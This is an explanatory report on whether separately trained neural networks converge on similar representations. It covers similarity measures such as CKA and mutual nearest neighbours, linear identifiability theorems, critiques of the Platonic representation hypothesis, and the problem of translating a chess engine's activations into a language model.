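# Representational convergence between neural networks as grounds for translating between them

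## What translating between two networks requires

Representational convergence is the claim that separately trained neural networks come to represent the same inputs in increasingly similar ways. If two networks arrange their inputs similarly, a simple function might translate one network's representations into the other's, even if one of them doesn't process language.

In chess, for example, the neural network Leela Chess Zero has 240 million parameters and plays at near-superhuman strength without searching ahead, but it outputs only a probability for each legal move and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call such engines "silent experts". Language models can write fluently about any position but play less well, and a fluent defence of a weak move is of little use. On a scale that Bhaskar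 and colleagues anchored to ratings on the chess site Lichess, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 2201 over 32 games each, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster. Older models were far weaker. *LLM CHESS* (2025) put the best model it tested, OpenAI's o3, at about 758 against an engine, though on a different scale.

One way to combine a chess engine's playing strength with a language model's ability to explain moves is to paste the engine's output into the model's prompt as text. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, argue that this discards much of the engine's work. A list of top moves and scores omits both the probabilities of all the other moves and the intermediate features the engine computes, such as king safety and piece coordination. Both groups therefore feed the engine's internal numbers into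 a language model, which cannot use them until they are translated.

### Activations and their arbitrary coordinates

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights learned in training, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and the vector they form is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Leela has 15 layers, and each holds a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

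*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) gives an example of what such vectors contain. In one position, a bishop on d3 guards the square h7, which lets the queen capture there with checkmate. The study found that layers 1, 7 and 8 copy the information that the bishop controls h7 into the vector for that square. Cutting those three connections lowered the probability of the queen move from 28.75% to 23.35%, and pushing the activations hard in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.7%. The move therefore depends on information in the vector, but that information is spread over several layers, and the numbers in the vector aren't labelled with what they represent.

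A less demanding way to look for such content is to train a probe, a small classifier that tests whether a network's activations carry a given piece of information. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the information is present. If it fails, either the information is missing or the classifier is too weak to extract it. Harini and colleagues trained a probe of about 0.7 million parameters on Leela's activations to predict the move that a human of a given rating would play. It matched the human move 14% of the time, worse than a language model with no engine.

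Even where two networks carry exactly the same information, their activations can look nothing alike. Take a network with two layers and no nonlinearity. The input x becomes the activations W₁x, and the output is W₂W₁x. Now choose any invertible matrix M, meaning one whose effect another matrix M⁻¹ can undo. Then

W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁).

The right-hand side is a second network, with first-layer weights MW₁ and second-layer weights W₂M⁻¹. It gives the same output as the first for every input, but its hidden activations are MW₁x instead of W₁x.

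Two chess networks can compute the same output from different activations. Suppose one network's activations are a, the lead in material, and b, the safety of the king, and its next layer computes 2a + b. Another network's activations are a + b and a − b, and its next layer computes 1.5(a + b) + 0.5(a − b), which also equals 2a + b. The two networks would play identically, but someone who compared their activations one by one would conclude that they have little in common. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, make the same argument for a single layer of an ordinary network. If the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse, the layer's output doesn't change.

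Nonlinear functions restrict this freedom. The most common, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Tripling a number or swapping two numbers has the same effect before ReLU as after it, but mixing numbers, such as subtracting one from another, does not. If a = −1 and b = −3, ReLU turns both into zero, and no later layer can recover the difference a − b = 2. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which matrices each nonlinearity allows. With no nonlinearity, any invertible matrix is allowed. ReLU allows only reordering combined with positive rescaling, and the sigmoid function, which squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1, allows only reordering.

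In a test on a small image classifier, one layer was transformed, everything up to it was frozen, and the rest was retrained for 50 epochs. The network recovered much better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation, as the algebra predicts.

Transformers, the architecture behind both Leela and current language models, allow more changes of basis that leave the network's function unchanged. Each layer adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream, and no ReLU acts on that stream directly. Instead, a normalisation step, usually RMSNorm, rescales the vector to a standard length. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so, as *ARO* (2026) points out, applying one rotation to every matrix that touches the stream leaves the transformer's function unchanged, provided that the same rotation runs through the embeddings, all the layers and the output. The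 attention heads, which move information between positions, allow a wider range of changes. According to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), any invertible change of basis inside them cancels out, although some ways of encoding word order restrict it.

Two networks trained by the same procedure can't be expected to share coordinates either. Kornblith and colleagues note that when the random starting weights favour no direction, a rotated version of a training run is exactly as likely as the original.

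This algebra applies to pairs of networks that compute the same function. It shows that different numbers are not evidence of different content, but it gives no reason to expect that a chess engine and a language model, which compute very different functions, differ only by a change of coordinates. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how complex the translating map is allowed to be.

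### How much freedom a map has

The table ranks the usual candidate maps from least to most flexible. The counts are for a map between two vectors of 1,024 numbers, except in the last row.

| Map | What it can do | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder the coordinates | None beyond the choice of order |
| Rotation (or reflection) | Turn the whole space; distances and angles stay the same | 523,776 |
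| Affine map | Also stretch, shear and shift | 1,049,600 |
| Small multilayer network, with 4,096 hidden units | Also bend the space and compute new features | About 8.4 million |
| Cross-attention | Select what to pass on according to the state of the receiving network | About 470 million in QUEEN, the system of Bhaskar and colleagues |

The first three rows are nested because every permutation is a rotation or reflection, both of which are affine maps. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) set out a hierarchy of this kind and match each level to the network components that permit it. They also show how to handle networks of unequal width, where a rotation becomes a map that places the smaller space inside the larger one and preserves all distances.

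With cross-attention, the language model can take different information from the same chess position at different points in a sentence, which no fixed matrix allows. For every word it processes, the model computes a weight for each of the engine's 64 square vectors and takes in the weighted mixture. In this report, "simple map" covers the table's rows up to and including the affine row, and "learned interface" means any trained parameters, however many, that feed one network's activations into another.

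The more flexible the map between two networks, the less a successful translation shows about how similar their representations are. If a rotation carries one network's representations onto the other's, the distances between inputs are the same in both, which is a strong form of similarity. If the translation takes an affine map, the networks share only the information that a weighted sum can extract, and a feature that is prominent in one may barely register in the other. A multilayer network can combine features into new ones that the source network never computed. In chess, for example, an interface with hundreds of millions of weights may itself do a good part of the computation needed to play.

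Even linear maps are more flexible than they look. To fit or test one, a researcher needs paired examples, meaning inputs for which both networks' representations are known. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) took theirs from Wikipedia, giving each image to a vision model and its caption to a language model. In chess, a pair could be a position for the engine and a written description of it for the language model.

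Leela's vectors have 1,024 numbers, and those of Qwen3-8B, one of the language models that Harini and colleagues used, have 4,096. A linear map from one to the other has 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights, 1,024 for each output number. Each paired example imposes one equation on each output number's weights. If there are no more than 1,024 examples and Leela's vectors for them are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), those equations have an exact solution whatever the targets are. A linear map could therefore fit the examples perfectly even if the targets were the language model's activations for descriptions of the wrong positions, its activations for unrelated text, or random numbers.

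More data reduces this overfitting only slowly. With 2,048 examples, a least-squares fit to pure noise still accounts for about half of the variation in the targets, and with 10,240 examples it accounts for about a tenth. In a related result, Kornblith and colleagues proved that any similarity score that ignores invertible linear changes gives the same value to every full-rank representation at least as wide as the number of examples, so it cannot be used to distinguish a good match from a useless one in that case.

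Only success on held-out examples, those not used in the fitting, is evidence of shared structure. In chess, successive positions in a game differ by a single move, so a test set drawn from the same games as the training set is barely held out.

### Scoring similarity without fitting a map

Researchers often skip the map and compare the two arrangements of inputs directly. Two scores dominate the literature on convergence.

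Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are similar in the other. Put the first network's activations for n inputs in a matrix X, with one row per input, and the second network's activations for the same inputs in Y. Subtract each column's mean. The linear version of the score, as Kornblith and colleagues define it, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

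where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number results from writing out each network's table of similarities between all pairs of inputs and taking the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either network's activations does not affect it, and neither does scaling them all by a common factor. Stretching some directions more than others does.

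CKA can be low even when a linear map translates between two networks without error. Suppose one network's activations vary equally in all 1,024 directions, and a second network's activations are identical except that one direction is stretched enormously. A linear map still translates between them exactly, but their CKA falls towards 1/√1,024, or about 0.03. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states more generally that unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features can all lower CKA while the underlying alignment remains exact. It also proves that high linear CKA implies a good fit both for a rotation with scaling and for a regularised linear regression. But a good fit here means one that captures the bulk of the variation. If a concept occupies a direction in which the activations hardly vary, the translation can lose that concept even when CKA is close to 1.

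The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score ignores distances and looks only at which inputs lie closest together. For each input i, let N(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in the first network and N′(i) the corresponding set in the second. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

In this example, five chess positions, A to E, are each paired with a written description, and k = 2. For simplicity, each network's representation is a single number. The engine places A to E at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 8, and the language model places their descriptions at 0, 1.5, 5, 3 and 9.

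| Position | Two nearest in the engine | Two nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, D | 1 of 2 |
| B | A, C | A, D | 1 of 2 |
| C | A, B | B, D | 1 of 2 |
| D | C, E | B, C | 1 of 2 |
| E | C, D | C, D | 2 of 2 |

The score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.6, which is only slightly above what two unrelated networks would be expected to score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), which here is 2/4 = 0.5. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, it would be about 0.01, and a score of 0.6 would be remarkable.

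A high neighbour score does not guarantee a simple map, though. For example, bending a straight, evenly spaced row of points into a horseshoe with the ends well apart preserves every point's nearest neighbours, yet no affine map turns the row into the horseshoe or the horseshoe back into the row.

### Two inferences and three views

Arguments for translating between networks run in two directions, and they need separate tests.

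A high similarity score between two networks is evidence that a simple function can translate concepts between them, but the strength of that evidence depends on the measure. A CKA near 1 implies that a linear map can carry over most of the variation, on inputs like those measured, while a high nearest-neighbour score implies much less. Both scores are averages over many inputs and features, so neither guarantees that the map will preserve a particular feature, such as the one a person needs to understand why a chess engine prefers a quiet bishop move.

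The other inference, that two networks must represent the world alike because a map between them performs well, has two weaknesses. A flexible enough map can perform well even if the representations differ. A map can also work in only one direction, which is compatible with very different representations. If one network's activations retain every detail of the board, a linear map can recover from them whatever a cruder network computes by weighted sums over those details. The reverse map fails because the cruder network has discarded the details.

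Researchers disagree about how much networks' representations converge. Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is that capable networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data or objective. Gröger and colleagues hold that the convergence is partial. In their view, networks come to agree on which items are neighbours, but much of the agreement on overall geometry that earlier studies reported came from the size of the networks. A third view is that a network trained on a narrow objective, such as choosing chess moves, diverges from language models, because many different representations are good enough for a single task and training on it does not favour the one that language requires.

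## The view that networks converge on one representation

Huh and colleagues treat training data as records of events in the world, made by cameras, microphones and writers. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence about the same dog, for example, record the same event. They argue that a network has to capture the underlying events to predict either kind of record well, so networks trained on different records should end up with the same model of those events. They compare training data to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and call the shared model the platonic representation.

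This view combines two claims. The first, which researchers already called the Anna Karenina scenario, is that all networks that perform well represent their inputs alike, as all happy families are alike in Tolstoy's novel. Huh and colleagues add a second, that the shared representation is a statistical model of reality, meaning a model of how probable events are and which ones occur together. Translation between networks doesn't depend on the second claim, because concepts could still be translated between two networks that misrepresent the world in the same way.

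"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that a simple, easy-to-find function will translate between aligned representations. A language model still couldn't process raw pixels, because an image encoder would first have to turn them into a representation. But if the representations are aligned, paired examples would mainly reduce the amount of data needed, and convergence might explain why some methods can translate without any pairs.

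### Three pressures towards convergence

Each task a network must perform rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell cats from cars could do so by detecting wheels. If it must also name the cat's breed, judge the car's distance and predict which of them will move, far fewer representations will work. Huh and colleagues infer that training on more tasks and more data leaves a smaller set of workable representations. They count language modelling as training on many tasks, since predicting the next word can require grammar in one sentence and arithmetic in another.

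The size of the network matters too. Suppose that a single best representation exists and that the usual training objectives roughly share it. A small network may be unable to express this representation and will instead learn an approximation that depends on its architecture. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, and so to converge on it.

Greater size could also make networks converge less, because a larger network can fit the same data in many more ways. Huh and colleagues reply that deep networks tend to find simple fits even when training doesn't explicitly reward simplicity, and they conjecture that this bias grows with size.

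*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) analyses an idealised setting in which it is clearest how much convergence depends on simplicity. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives an action, emits an output and moves to a new state. One example emits 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for as long as the action is "continue", and freezes for a step when the action is "stay". Two states are enough for this, but a machine with four states can behave identically. Cifuentes proves that some simple behaviours have implementations so different that no map between them even approximately preserves their structure.

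The result changes for linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose updates are matrices, if they are as small as possible. When such a machine behaves closely enough like a target that some finite linear transducer can produce, an approximate map leads from it to the smallest machine for that target, and the map's error grows only in proportion to the difference in behaviour. Similar behaviour therefore implies similar structure, provided that the machines contain nothing superfluous. It is unclear whether trained networks contain such minimal machines, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found linear transducers in the hidden layers of modern models. The result also applies only to machines that take the same actions and produce the same outputs.

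### Deriving a shared representation from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also use a mathematical argument to propose one candidate for the platonic representation. The argument concerns contrastive learners, which are networks trained to tell pairs of observations that belong together from pairs that don't.

The argument assumes a world that is a sequence of discrete events. Each event has exactly one picture and one caption, and either one identifies the event. Let P(a, b) be the probability of drawing a and b as a pair of observations that occur within a fixed time window of each other, and let P(a) and P(b) be their separate probabilities. A contrastive learner is trained on some pairs drawn from the same window and some drawn independently. It assigns a vector f(x) to each observation x and must classify each pair as one kind or the other from the dot product of its two vectors.

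By Bayes' rule, the best possible judgement uses the logarithm of the odds that the pair came from one window, which is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where the constant c reflects how many pairs of each kind the training set contains. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. If rain and umbrellas each have probability 0.1 and the pair has probability 0.05, chance would predict 0.01, so the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. A fully trained contrastive learner therefore arranges its vectors so that

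f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c.

Pictures and captions each correspond one to one with events, so two pictures or two captions occur together exactly as often as the events they represent. A learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on captions therefore arrive at the same table of dot products, apart from the constant.

In this idealised world, a simple map between the two networks must exist. Subtracting the average vector from each network's representations removes the constants and leaves both networks with the same table of dot products. Their vectors can then differ only by a rotation or reflection, after padding the narrower vectors with zeros if the networks differ in width. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, place the hypothesis at the top of their ranking of alignment criteria because the idealised learners agree on all distances.

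Not every table of PMI values can be written as a table of dot products, though. Huh and colleagues prove that this is possible under three demanding conditions: no two distinct events occur together more often than chance, all pairs of distinct events have nearly the same PMI, and each event recurs near itself often enough. For 1,000 equally common events that occur near one another at about half the chance rate, the rates for different pairs can differ by only about 0.7%. In such a world, dogs would occur with leads hardly more often than with volcanoes, so there would be little structure to learn. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues call them "somewhat strict" and expect that they can be relaxed.

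Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise further objections. Co-occurrence statistics may differ between datasets or modalities. Representations have at most a few thousand dimensions, while the PMI table covers billions of items. The dot products could match the table only if it had a much simpler structure than its size suggests, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that it does. Contrastive models such as CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, also learn a scale factor for their dot products, which changes the optimal arrangement of vectors. Finally, most language models and many image models aren't contrastive learners.

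The one-to-one assumption fails in obvious cases. Huh and colleagues give the examples of watching a total solar eclipse, which words may not capture, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys. They suggest that alignment is limited by how much information the two kinds of record share. In a preliminary test, they had a language model condense detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and found that longer captions aligned better with the vision models' representations.

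They also tested the co-occurrence argument on colour. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart from small photographs, computed the PMI of their colours, and placed the colours in three dimensions so that those with high PMI lay close together. They made similar layouts from the distances between 20 colour words in two language models. All the layouts looked roughly like a standard map of how people perceive colour. This is suggestive, but the comparison covers 20 colour words and was made by eye, after the best-fitting rotation and scaling.

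Later attempts at a stronger proof have also had trouble. A theorem about JEPAs, networks that predict the representation of one view of a scene from another view, states the hypothesis as agreement up to a single rotation. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) finds a flaw in the theorem's proof. It also cautions experimenters that a good score after fitting a rotation shows that a rotation aligns the two networks tested, but doesn't show that training had to produce representations that agree up to rotation.

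### How far vision and language models agree

The empirical evidence for convergence doesn't depend on the idealised world. Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They measured each model's competence by how many of a benchmark's 19 image-classification tasks it solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance on it. They then computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with k = 10, on 1,000 photographs of places for pairs of models of similar competence. The more tasks the models solved, the more their neighbourhoods agreed. Weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other.

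Sixty of the 78 models are contrastively trained ResNets of just two sizes, and they differ mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic. A model trained on artificial patterns is likely both to perform badly on photographs and to arrange them in an unusual way. The trend may therefore partly reflect how closely a model's training images resembled the test images, rather than how competent the model is.

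Comparing vision models with language models is a harder test because the networks share neither inputs nor outputs. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They took language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, and measured how well each model predicted ordinary web text. The vision models were transformers of various sizes, trained to classify images, fill in missing patches, give consistent representations of altered copies of an image, or match images to captions. For each pair of models, they averaged the language model's activations over the words of a caption, compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other, and kept the highest score.

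Alignment between vision and language models rose roughly linearly with the quality of the language model, and better vision models also aligned better with language models. CLIP, whose training included captions, scored highest, but its alignment dropped after further training on image classification alone. Language models that aligned more closely with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

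The highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that an image and its caption shared, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 for a single pair of layers, and somewhat more for the best of many pairs, so the agreement is above chance but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and 1 is noise or a major difference that still needs explaining.

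Their choice of score also affects what the results imply for translation. With CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality, and it became clearer as they restricted the comparison to closer neighbours. They defend the restriction by arguing that the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable if the question is whether networks group the same things together, but for translation, agreement among neighbours is much weaker evidence than a high CKA would be. Shi and colleagues point out that the hypothesis is about all distances, while the evidence for it comes from one of the weakest criteria in their ranking.

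Gröger and colleagues recalibrate such scores and conclude that convergence is partial. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the hypothesis more support. It compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the items, and finds that agreement between them remains after calibration and generally increases with model capacity. The agreement weakens substantially, however, when the lengths of the links must also match.

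Even if networks are converging, the cause might be how people build them rather than the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason as people do, and that available hardware favours certain designs. Either could make networks more alike.

### When a linear map must exist

The trend and the scores don't establish how alike two representations must be to count as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis can't be assessed until its proponents name the transformations they allow. Convergence on a small sample is nearly trivial if they allow every invertible linear map, but if they require identical distances, networks with different widths and objectives generally won't count as having the same representation.

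Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, do name the transformation, and they prove that it must exist under stated conditions. Their theorem covers networks that end in the way most classifiers and language models do. The last hidden layer turns an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers. Each possible output y, such as an image label or a token (a word or piece of a word), has its own vector g(y). The probability of y is

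p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. GPT-2, GPT-3 and the text model BERT have this form, as do some contrastive image models.

Take two such networks, with vectors f and g in one and f′ and g′ in the other, and suppose that they give exactly the same probability to every output for every input. Choose two outputs a and b. When one probability is divided by the other, the sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

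f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) = log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)].

The right-hand side is the same for both networks, so the left-hand sides are equal too:

f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x) · (g′(a) − g′(b)).

If M = 1, this already settles the matter. When the difference between the output vectors is 2 in one network and 0.5 in the other, f′(x) must be 4f(x) for every input. For larger M, choose M pairs of outputs and write the differences as the columns of two square matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

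f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x).

The matrix in front of f(x) doesn't depend on x, so the same linear map translates one network's last layer into the other's for all inputs.

The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It can hold only if there are at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of roughly a thousand numbers. A classifier with ten labels has enough only if its last hidden layer has nine dimensions or fewer.

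The map in the theorem is linear but need not be a rotation, so the two networks could still have a low CKA. Some training objectives restrict the map further. According to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), contrastive learners trained with InfoNCE, a widely used loss, agree up to rotation, reflection and shift if the variations among the paired training views satisfy a symmetry condition.

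Real networks never have exactly equal outputs, so Roeder and colleagues tested how close they come to what the theorem predicts. They used canonical correlation, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of activations that correlate best and averages the correlations. The score is 1 if the two representations are linearly related and 0 if they are unrelated. On an artificial task with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, where all the conditions held, the score for two separately trained networks rose to nearly 1. For contrastive models trained on small photographs, the score rose with more training, more data, and wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

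Roeder and colleagues also compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. Strictly, the theorem also requires the two representations to have the same number of dimensions. These models differ in width, so the researchers first reduced each model's activations to the same number of main directions of variation.

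### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Huh and colleagues cited theoretical work for the claim that models with similar outputs also have similar internal activations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that this isn't always true for networks of the kind that Roeder and colleagues studied. They measured the difference between two networks' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two probability distributions are identical. For any positive threshold, there are two networks whose KL divergence is below it but whose last layers aren't close to linearly related.

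KL divergence weights every output by its probability, while the proof of linear identifiability treats all outputs alike. Suppose one network gives the label "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a picture of a cat, and another gives it one in a billion. This difference adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. But the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9, and the proof recovers f(x) from such logarithms.

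Nielsen and colleagues use a construction in which a network's representations form one cluster per label, each closest in direction to its label's output vector. A second network has the same clusters in a different order. If the output vectors are long, both networks are almost certain of the right label and differ only in how they rank the wrong ones, which have negligible probability. Yet for some reorderings, no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. In a simulation, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

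Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with ten labels and only two dimensions in the last hidden layer. In one training run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their canonical correlation was only 0.55. This shows that equally good networks can differ internally. It doesn't show that networks with nearly identical outputs can, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1, far from zero. Having only two dimensions probably also makes reordering more likely, since each of ten clusters arranged in a ring has just two neighbours.

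Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between output distributions, based on how much the logarithms of the probabilities vary. A small distance of this kind does guarantee similar representations. If the distance is ε and the last layer has M dimensions, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only if it is below 1, which requires ε to be below 0.25 for 2 dimensions and below about 0.00012 for 4,096. The two image classifiers were about 1.55 apart, which is too far for the bound to be informative.

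One experiment supports the idea that greater capacity promotes convergence. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, on an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, and kept those that were more than 90% accurate. The wider networks were closer to each other in the stricter distance and had more similar representations. Larger networks may therefore tend towards similar solutions even where no theorem guarantees it. Finding conditions that would guarantee a linear relation for layers before the last one remains an open problem.

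### Shared attributes as a source of alignment

Linear identifiability can't explain why vision models align with language models, because the two kinds of model have different outputs. Bangachev and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't require common outputs. In their model, every object has a small set of attributes, such as being furry, red or outdoors, and each network represents the object as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each attribute. An object's attributes are the same for all networks, but the vectors, their weights and the amount of random error vary from network to network.

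To test this, they took 30 representations of captioned photographs, drawn from text, image, multimodal and language models. For each one they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites every activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary had 16,384 entries, with 32 to 128 active at a time depending on the type of model. Neighbourhoods computed from the active entries usually agreed better than those computed from the original activations, especially between models of different modalities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of the same modality.

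They also matched the entries of one dictionary to those of another as well as possible, and compared the resulting correlation with the one they got after shuffling the objects. The two differed by thousands of standard deviations, which rules out coincidence. But with so many data points, even a modest correlation would be statistically overwhelming, so this difference is a poor measure of how strong the match is.

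A further experiment compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words, in groups of 500 ordered by frequency. Rarer words aligned less well, and alignment fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how estimation errors usually shrink with more data. The pattern persisted among words that every model treats as a single token, and among words of a single part of speech. This suggests that some of the gap between networks is noise that more data would reduce. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for much larger ones.

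Two networks can encode exactly the same attributes linearly and still lack a good linear map between their original activations. In a 1,024-dimensional representation, 16,384 attributes can't all have independent directions, so their vectors have to overlap, and they may overlap differently in each network. In the worst case, with unrelated random dictionaries and attributes that are independent and equally common, the best linear map from a 1,024-dimensional representation would capture only about a sixteenth of the variation in the other network. An accurate translation would require identifying which attributes are active, which is a nonlinear step, and then adding up the other network's vectors for them. Real attributes are neither independent nor equally common, so linear maps should do better in practice.

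### Networks with different outputs

Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks that must perform well on many tasks and say that special-purpose systems might not converge. Setting that limit aside, their co-occurrence argument fits chess in one respect, because a position and its standard written record each determine the other and so are an exact counterpart to a picture and its caption. But the argument also requires both networks to be contrastive learners with the same co-occurrence statistics. Leela learned to choose moves by playing against itself, while a language model learned to predict text, only a small part of which is about chess.

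The theorem of Roeder and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it requires two networks to assign the same probabilities to the same outputs. A language model's outputs are tokens, and Leela assigns no probability to most of them, including those needed to explain a move.

Restricting the comparison to moves doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a language model had a single token for every chess move and gave each move exactly the probability that Leela gives it. Chess has fewer than 2,000 distinct moves, counted by starting square, destination and promotion. The last layer of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the equations in the proof would leave more than half of them undetermined. Terms such as "pin" or "exposed king" could depend on those undetermined dimensions, and even perfect agreement about moves would not tie them to anything in Leela.

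## The view that convergence is partial and partly an effect of measurement

Huh and colleagues' main evidence for convergence is that similarity scores rise as models become more capable. But more capable models are usually larger too, and some scores rise with size even when two networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this effect and concluded that convergence is partial. Other researchers have since challenged their conclusions, often using the same models and the same 1,024 captioned images.

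### How size raises a score by chance

Suppose two networks are unrelated and each represents an input by d random numbers. Their CKA should be zero, but with a limited number of inputs, n, it isn't. CKA adds up the squared covariance between every feature of one network and every feature of the other. Unrelated features still have a small covariance in any finite sample, and squares can't cancel each other out. There are d² pairs of features, so in wide networks the total is substantial. After division by the normalising terms, the expected score is about

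d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.43 if each had 768 features, and about 0.89 if each had 8,192, the width of the largest language model in the comparison.

Trained networks have a lower chance level than this because their activations vary mostly in a few directions. The participation ratio measures the effective number of directions. It is close to 1 if a single direction dominates and equals m if the activations vary equally in m directions. Shi and colleagues show that two networks with participation ratios P and P′ have an average CKA of √(PP′)/(n − 1) when their n inputs are matched at random. With 100 effective directions in each network and 1,024 inputs, the average is about 0.1.

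Width also inflates measurements of real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two networks share only part of their signal, however small, their measured CKA approaches 1 as they become wider, unless the number of inputs grows too. The neighbour score doesn't have this problem, since its chance level of k/(n − 1) doesn't depend on width.

Searching for the best pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did, adds a second bias. The reported score is the highest of 384 for a 12-layer and a 32-layer network, and the highest of 960 for a 12-layer and an 80-layer network. The highest of many chance results is above their average, and it tends to rise with the number of results. Gröger and colleagues prove that, if all layer pairs have the same chance level, this excess grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. The limit is therefore only about 7% higher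 for 960 pairs than for 384. But deeper networks are usually wider too, so the two biases add up.

### Calibration by shuffling

To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the networks themselves:

1. Compute the score with every image matched to its own caption. If the study reports the best layer pair, search all the pairs and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer. Then repeat the whole computation, including the search.
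3. Do this many times, for example 200.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold t. Unrelated networks would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
5. Convert the real score s into (s − t)/(1 − t), or into zero if s is below t.

Shuffling changes which activations are paired across the two networks but not the activations themselves, so the shuffled scores contain the same inflation as the real one. Correcting for this inflation can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a larger model scores 0.65 with a threshold of 0.60. Subtracting the threshold from each score and dividing by one minus the threshold gives calibrated scores of 0.20 for the small model and 0.125 for the larger one, so the larger model is now less similar than the small one.

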